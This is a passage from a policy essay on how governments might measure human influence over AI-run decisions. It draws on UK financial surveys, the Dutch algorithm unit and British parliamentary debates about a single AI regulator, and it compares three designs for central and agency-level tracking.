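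The department also writes these answers about itself, in prose. "A caseworker reviews every recommendation" may be true even of the benefits officer who has four minutes per claim, and a researcher cannot add up such sentences or compare them from year to year. A measure would need numbers, such as how many recommendations the caseworker changed.

### Asking financial firms how automated their decisions are

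The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise Britain's financial firms, have surveyed firms about AI several times. In the survey published in November 2024, 75 per cent of the 118 firms that responded already used AI.

They asked firms how far each use automated decisions. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55 per cent of uses. They described about a quarter of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve a person in critical or unclear cases. Only 2 per cent of all uses were fully autonomous. This question comes closer to measuring human influence than a count of uses does, because it covers how work is divided between people and systems.

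A small percentage of AI uses can account for a large percentage of decisions. Suppose a bank has 100 AI uses. Two are fully autonomous checks that each approve or block a million payments a day, and the other 98 each help staff with 1,000 decisions a day. The autonomous checks are 2 per cent of the uses but make about 95 per cent of the decisions. That might be reasonable, since no bank could have staff inspect every card payment. But someone tracking human influence would want to know how many decisions each use covers and how much they matter, as well as the number of uses.

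The regulators also asked how well firms understood the AI they used. About 46 per cent said they understood it only partially, and 34 per cent completely. Firms that buy a system from a supplier may be unable to examine how it works, and people who do not understand a system will find it harder to know when to overrule it. As in the other records, though, the firms were reporting on themselves. A design that involves a person in difficult cases shows only what the firm intends, and the supervisors would have to examine case files to find out how often the person changed a decision.

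### The Dutch unit

The Netherlands comes closest to having a dedicated unit. In January 2023 its data protection authority opened a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. Demand for one arose from a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account. No single supervisor had been looking for that kind of harm across government.

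The unit looks for risks that appear in more than one sector, helps supervisors in different fields work together, and encourages them to interpret the rules the same way. About twice a year, it publishes a report on the risks of AI and algorithms in the Netherlands. If a hospital inspector and a financial supervisor each found a badly designed scoring system, the unit could notice that both systems had the same fault. Each supervisor keeps its own field and powers, so the unit isn't a single regulator for AI.

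The unit is only a partial exception, for three reasons. It covers the risks of algorithms in general, including discrimination and a lack of transparency, so human influence is one topic among several. It depends on what other supervisors and public bodies disclose, and the government's separate public register of algorithms also relies on organisations to describe their own systems. Finally, the unit's reports assess current risks and developments but do not provide a regular figure for how often people overturn automated decisions, which would be needed to tell whether human influence was rising or falling.

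The unit has one advantage over a new body. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An authority that enforces this right has legal grounds to ask an organisation what its staff really do with a system's output.

### Which of these measure influence, and which measure only use

None of the public records measures human influence directly and regularly. The British financial survey comes closest, but it covers one sector and relies on firms' own descriptions.

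| Source | What it covers | Use or influence? |
|---|---|---|
| American inventories | Agencies' AI uses, with set answers about safeguards | Use |
| British transparency records | Individual tools, with a written account of human review | Use, with some description of influence |
| British financial survey | Firms' AI uses and how automated each one is | Use, and partly influence |
| Dutch unit's reports | Risks from algorithms across sectors | Neither as a regular figure |
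| *Tracking AI Influence* | Indicators of AI's influence on society | AI's influence, from which people's has to be inferred |
| Anthropic | Conversations that could distort a user's judgment | Influence, but only over individuals |
| Moon and Boudreaux | Who can settle a decision | Influence, with audits still in development |

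## Would tracking human influence fade if each agency kept its own part?

Tracking would probably fade, at least as a source of national figures. Some agencies would keep good records of how much influence people still had over their AI-run systems. But agencies would count different things, and those that had delegated the most to AI would have the least reason to admit it. Still, this concern is easier to track than earlier ones in some ways, mainly because computers can keep much of the record automatically.

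### The argument from analogy

The main reason to expect tracking to fade is what happened to gender equality and the environment. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When governments made gender equality and environmental protection part of every agency's work, most agencies did little about them.
2. The causes lay in how agencies work, not in the two subjects.
3. Human influence over AI-run systems is the same kind of concern, because it arises in many agencies and is the core mission of none.
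4. Agencies neglect tracking a concern for the same reasons that they neglect acting on it.
5. So if each agency tracks its own part of human influence, the tracking will fade.

Evaluators have thoroughly documented the neglect in premise 1, with exceptions where agencies had detailed duties and outside checks. It is less clear that these two concerns are typical of shared duties. Every government department keeps its own accounts, and bookkeeping has not faded, but departments follow common accounting rules, employ trained accountants and answer to an auditor. Shared tracking can therefore last, but it needs a lot of support.

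The claim about causes is a reasonable inference because very different agencies behaved similarly, but nobody has tested it by experiment. The concerns themselves may still have mattered. Some officials probably neglected gender equality because they disagreed with it, whereas few would object to people keeping a say in decisions. But women's and environmental movements pressed governments for decades, and no movement of that size supports human influence over AI-run systems.

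At least 13 British regulators have remits relating to AI, but none works only on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

The argument is weakest where it moves from acting on a concern to tracking it. Europe's transport indicators, which a specialist agency compiled, and Sweden's budget annex, which a single ministry writes, both continued for years while policy lagged behind. But when every department had to report its own part, as with gender equality in the EU budget or Canada's sustainable development strategies, the results were patchy. The evidence supports premise 4 for tracking that a government divides among its agencies, the arrangement in question here. The conclusion should still be "is likely to fade", not "will fade".

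### What carries over

Human influence would fall between the remits of existing bodies. In February 2026, officials from three British regulators described their remits to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). William Malcolm said the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can regulate AI wherever it processes personal data. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said some chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within its online safety remit.

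Suppose a ministry uses AI to draft its farming policy. The drafts contain no personal data and nobody publishes them online, so neither regulator would have grounds to ask whether officials still shape them. When the committee asked about gaps between the regulators, Breeze said nothing immediately came to mind. But the question was about harms, and officials can lose influence over a policy without anyone having a complaint.

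Agencies would also measure human influence in different ways. In a hypothetical example, a tax office, a benefits office and a hospital each report the share of AI recommendations that a person reviewed. The tax office counts every case an official approved on screen and reports 98 per cent. The benefits office counts only cases in which an officer opened the file and reports 35 per cent. The hospital counts cases in which a doctor saw the patient and reports 60 per cent. All three figures are accurate, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the tax office had the closest oversight.

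The committee of MPs and peers later said that having a "human in the loop" should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to examine the result, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). By that standard, the tax office might have to report a much lower figure.

Agencies would probably also hire tracking staff last and cut them first. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal duties. She described this as a cut of 35 per cent, so the money now buys what about £11.1 million bought in 2012. Since then the Commission has taken on more work, including gender pay gap reporting. The government had said it would talk to regulators about their future needs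 before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had not talked to the Commission.

The Commission is a dedicated unit, so its budget suggests that such units are vulnerable too. But its chair can at least complain to Parliament. An analyst who counts overruled recommendations inside a tax office could lose the post without anyone outside noticing.

### Twelve agencies and one total

A national total requires every agency to report, and to report in a comparable way. Suppose 12 agencies each manage this with probability 0.7 in any year, and that one agency's success has no bearing on another's. The chance that all 12 succeed is 0.7 multiplied by itself 12 times:

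0.7¹² ≈ 0.014

A full total would be possible in 1.4 per cent of years, or about one in 72. If each agency succeeded with probability 0.95, the chance would rise to 0.95¹², or 54 per cent. Even then, the chance of five complete years in a row, which would help to establish a trend, would be less than 5 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of a full total in a single year, each agency would have to succeed 99.1 per cent of the time.

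Requiring a full total is a strict test, and a partial figure is better than none. If each of the 12 agencies had a 0.7 chance of reporting in a given year, an average of 8.4 would report, but not always the same ones. Only about six would have comparable figures for any two years in a row (12 × 0.7 × 0.7), so a change in the partial total might mean only that different agencies had reported.

Real agencies are not independent, because they share a finance ministry. Suppose that in three years out of four each agency reports with probability 0.9, and that in the fourth year a government-wide budget cut lowers this to 0.1. The average probability is still 0.7. The chance that all 12 agencies report rises to 21 per cent (0.75 × 0.9¹²), because their good years now coincide. But in a year of cuts, only about one of the 12 reports. Three or fewer would report in about 24 per cent of all years,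 compared with 0.2 per cent if the agencies were independent.

The years with missing data would also be the ones that matter most, because departments short of money have the strongest reason to replace staff with AI. Suppose people properly review 60 per cent of decisions in each of 12 agencies of equal size. After a budget cut, four agencies automate their work, the share of their decisions that people properly review falls to 15 per cent, and they stop reporting. The published average, which now covers only the other eight agencies, stays at 60 per cent, while the true average has fallen to 45 per cent.

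### Agencies reporting on their own delegation

Self-reporting is probably less reliable for human influence than it was for gender equality. A roads ministry that ignored women gained little except saved effort, but a ministry that hands its casework to AI can save money, clear a backlog and win praise for modernising. An official who then reports that staff no longer check the system's decisions is pointing out a problem with the ministry's own reform.

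Kulveit and colleagues expect states to adopt AI for such savings and to keep up with rival states. They add a third reason, that AI systems a government can control will not build up their own power or challenge its authority out of conviction, as human officials sometimes do. Some leaders may therefore see a loss of human influence as a benefit.

A British case shows how an agency's own figures could mislead. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of those cases, she said, the people had not left permanently. Some might have come home over the land border with Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. If HMRC had counted only the payments it stopped, the system would have looked effective. A tracker of human influence would record how many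 families got the decision reversed and how long it took them.

An agency with few analysts left might also ask an AI system to compile its yearly figures on human influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI. The manager who signed the figures might then know as little about them as an overloaded benefits officer knows about the claims she approves.

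*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this loss of ability could become permanent, because institutions keep moving money and experts to the latest visible crisis until too few people remain to challenge an AI system's decisions. A register that lets people contest decisions needs maintenance, auditors and experts, so it would work worst when people needed it most. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. With such registers and guaranteed attention to less visible problems, this takes 25 to 35 years.

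Those numbers follow from Sahoo's choice of equations, so they are not a forecast for any real government. It is still sensible for an agency to start tracking while it employs people who remember doing the work without AI and can tell when a system's decisions are poor. Sahoo also proposes budgets for long-term work that only a supermajority of legislators could change. This would protect tracking from a cut across all 12 agencies, although few governments give any office that much security.

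### Losses that no single agency can see

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce one another. People and companies use influence in one area to gain it in another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes.

In a hypothetical case, companies replace many of their staff with AI, and the labour ministry records a fall in employment. The companies spend part of the savings on lobbying, and the office that registers lobbyists records more meetings. Parliament then relaxes a rule requiring human review, and its clerks record one amended law. This allows more companies to automate. Each office has a correct figure and each change looks modest, but nobody is responsible for checking whether one led to the next.

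A remedy in one area can also hide a loss in another. A government might restrict AI-made content to protect its country's culture, and the media regulator would report that the restriction was working. But the restriction would give the government more power over what citizens see and read, which could weaken their influence over the government.

Kulveit and colleagues want indicators of how losses of human influence spread. They also want researchers to examine AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, where economic and political power meet, and to look for similar patterns in earlier technological change.

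So far the evidence for such loops is mostly argument and historical comparison. Even with every agency's figures, a central body would struggle to show that the lobbying caused the change in the law, but it could at least notice the order of events and ask someone to investigate.

### What could make this concern easier to track

Here too, tracking is easier than acting. A benefits office can count how often its staff overrule a system while still using it, just as foresters can count owls while still cutting timber.

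AI-run systems can also keep most of the record automatically, whereas officials had to decide to collect figures on women and often did not. Software that handles benefit claims could log what it recommended on each claim, what the officer decided, how long the file was open, and whether an appeal changed the result. From these logs, the office could calculate how often staff overrule the system, how long they spend on a case, what share of files nobody opens, and how many appeals succeed. If the government required such logs whenever it bought software, reporting would take little staff time and would be more likely to survive a budget cut.

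A log can show that a file was open on an officer's screen, but not whether the officer was reading it. Several companies may also contribute to one decision. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it is often hard to see where in a supply chain a decision happens, or even whether it happens in Britain. In such cases, the agency's log might contain only the last step.

Some laws already require people to have a part in decisions. British data protection law requires safeguards when organisations make automated decisions about people, and the ICO must write a code of practice on them. The ICO is also gaining powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses. The EU's AI Act will go further once its rules on high-risk systems apply, by requiring those systems to record events automatically and allow people to oversee them.

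A legal duty gives a tracker something definite to count, but it also gives organisations a reason to present a token reviewer as a real one. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to try to get around limits on AI, especially expensive ones, and they regard mandatory human oversight mostly as a stopgap. If they are right, organisations will keep declaring that a person reviews every decision even after the reviews become meaningless. Logs and samples of files would be better evidence than these declarations.

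### The British dispute over a single regulator

Britain has been debating the related question of whether existing regulators can deal with AI or whether AI needs its own regulator. An earlier inquiry concluded that the country "does not need a new AI regulator" and that all regulators must adapt, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. But it also supported an independent statutory body to advise government and the regulators.

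In July 2024 the UK government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but by the autumn of 2026 it had not introduced a dedicated bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". It called for a new law and a new regulator.

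The Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), describes an independent body, set up in law, that would receive concerns about AI, monitor harms and risks, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The committee also wanted high-risk systems to need advance approval. Stephenson and Malcolm had told it that their organisations had no power to veto a new AI product.

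Those who prefer existing regulators emphasise the knowledge those regulators already have. In a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, supported common principles for existing regulators and opposed a single AI regulator. Ofcom already employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central body might impose one approach on fields as different as healthcare and legal services. The ICO did not consider AI's challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

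Existing regulators can also track human influence more easily because they already have legal powers to demand records from the organisations they supervise. Dividing the work among them leaves no single office for a hostile government to abolish, as the US Congress did with its Office of Technology Assessment.

Supporters of a single body can point to gaps and delays. Stephenson said that police had first used live facial recognition in 2016 and the government was only now looking into regulating it. She also described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He struggled to find any remedy short of going to court, which he could not have afforded without her Commission's help. A single body would give people one place to complain, and it could use one method, take responsibility for the whole subject and look across sectors.

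Part of the disagreement is about what AI resembles. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared it with medicines, which have their own regulator. Breeze wondered whether it was closer to a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which governments mostly leave to the regulators of the sectors that use it. He did not oppose a central body but wanted it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom.

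Sector knowledge is a stronger reason for each agency to write its own rules than for each to do its own tracking. Hospitals and courts may need different rules on when a person must review an AI recommendation, but they need the same definition of a review if their figures are to be added up or compared.

Ministers have not settled the question. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote in September that the government was still examining how existing institutions needed to respond and had ruled out no options. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also proposed a new regulator in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

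### How a regulator differs from a tracker

A regulator tells organisations what they may do and acts when they break the rules, whereas a tracker only measures and publishes. The same body could do both, as the human rights committee seems to want, but there are several reasons to separate them:

- Organisations have more reason to hide things from a body that can fine them. A tracker can promise not to use an individual return as grounds for punishment.
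- A regulator's records mostly reflect complaints and investigations. Human influence can decline without a single breach of the rules, for instance if 12 agencies all automate lawfully in the same year.
- A regulator that reported a steady loss of human influence might seem to be reporting its own failure.

The second committee suggested a similar separation of roles for the most advanced AI. As Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains, ministers would decide what risks to accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause risky training or suspend a service. But the institute specialises in testing AI models, so it would not normally find out whether a tax inspector still reads the files.

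A private member's bill from Lord Chris Holmes came closer to creating a tracker. According to his *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025), the proposed AI Authority would monitor how well the whole regulatory framework worked and whether regulators applied principles such as transparency and accountability. But this would mainly track regulators' conduct, so Parliament would have to add a duty to measure how much influence people kept.

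The government did create one new body that spans departments. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he would chair an AI Cabinet Committee to take advantage of AI's opportunities while managing it safely, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records. A committee of ministers can settle disputes between departments and could order them to keep comparable records. But its members run the departments that would be reporting, so it would be a poor choice to do the counting.

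Burnham also promised to seek human control "at every level" of AI development, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This differs from human influence over AI-run systems. A company could fully control its AI model while a ministry uses it to make decisions that no official examines and no citizen can change.

### Three designs compared

A government could divide the work in at least three ways. It could leave tracking to each agency. It could create an observatory, a dedicated unit that collects its own evidence and publishes figures for every sector. Or it could combine the two, with agencies keeping the records and a small centre setting the definitions, adding up the results and publishing a list of what is missing.

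| Test | Agencies alone | One observatory | Agencies and a small centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the figures comparable? | Rarely, as each agency picks its own method | Yes, where it can get the records | Yes, where agencies follow the definitions |
| Who understands the sector? | The agency | Observatory staff, after some time | The agency |
| Who can reach the records? | The agency | The observatory, if the law gives it access | The agency, and the centre if the law lets it check |
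| Do agencies report on their own delegation? | Yes | No | Yes, unless the centre checks samples |
| Can anyone see across sectors? | No | Yes | Yes, as far as the returns allow |
| What can a budget cut do? | Stop the tracking in many agencies, unnoticed | End the tracking at once | Close the centre, though agencies may keep their records |

How much a centre would help depends on why agencies fail to report comparable figures. An agency's 0.7 chance of reporting comparably is the chance that it sends a figure multiplied by the chance that its method matches the others'. These might be, for example, 95 and 74 per cent. If the centre's definitions then made all the methods match, the chance of reporting comparably would rise to 0.95, and the chance of a full total would rise from 1.4 to 54 per cent.

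If the two numbers were reversed, so that agencies nearly always used a suitable method but sent a figure only 74 per cent of the time, the chance of a full total would be only 2.7 per cent (0.74¹²), even with perfect definitions. The centre would then need a legal duty on agencies to report, or money for their staff, more than it needed a good handbook. The European Commission's figures on gender equality spending had both faults: missing figures and unsuitable methods.

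The centre's list of missing figures would be useful even when the centre could not produce a total. In the earlier example, four agencies automated their work and stopped reporting. A centre would still publish an average of 60 per cent, but it would also name the four agencies, out of 12, whose figures were missing. Readers would know that the average was unreliable and which agencies to examine.

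An observatory is better at avoiding self-reporting, and it would not need to read every file. A random sample of 400 decisions from an agency is enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that people properly reviewed. At 15 minutes each, the 4,800 files from 12 agencies would take 1,200 hours to read, which is less than a year's work for one person. Getting the files would be harder, especially from the police, the armed forces or a private supplier.

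A government could give a small centre the same right to take samples. Otherwise the centre would have to trust agencies' own descriptions, and agencies can still assess themselves generously when they use a common method, as the EU's overstated climate spending shows. A combined arrangement with sampling rights does at least as well as agencies alone on every test in the table. The observatory would still be more independent, because its staff would choose all the evidence themselves.

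Either central body could lose its funding, but closing an observatory would mean losing most of its methods, staff and evidence together. If a small centre closed, agencies could keep logging under the same definitions, and a later government could use those logs to total the figures for the missing years. This would work only if the law required agencies to keep the logs even when no one asked for them.
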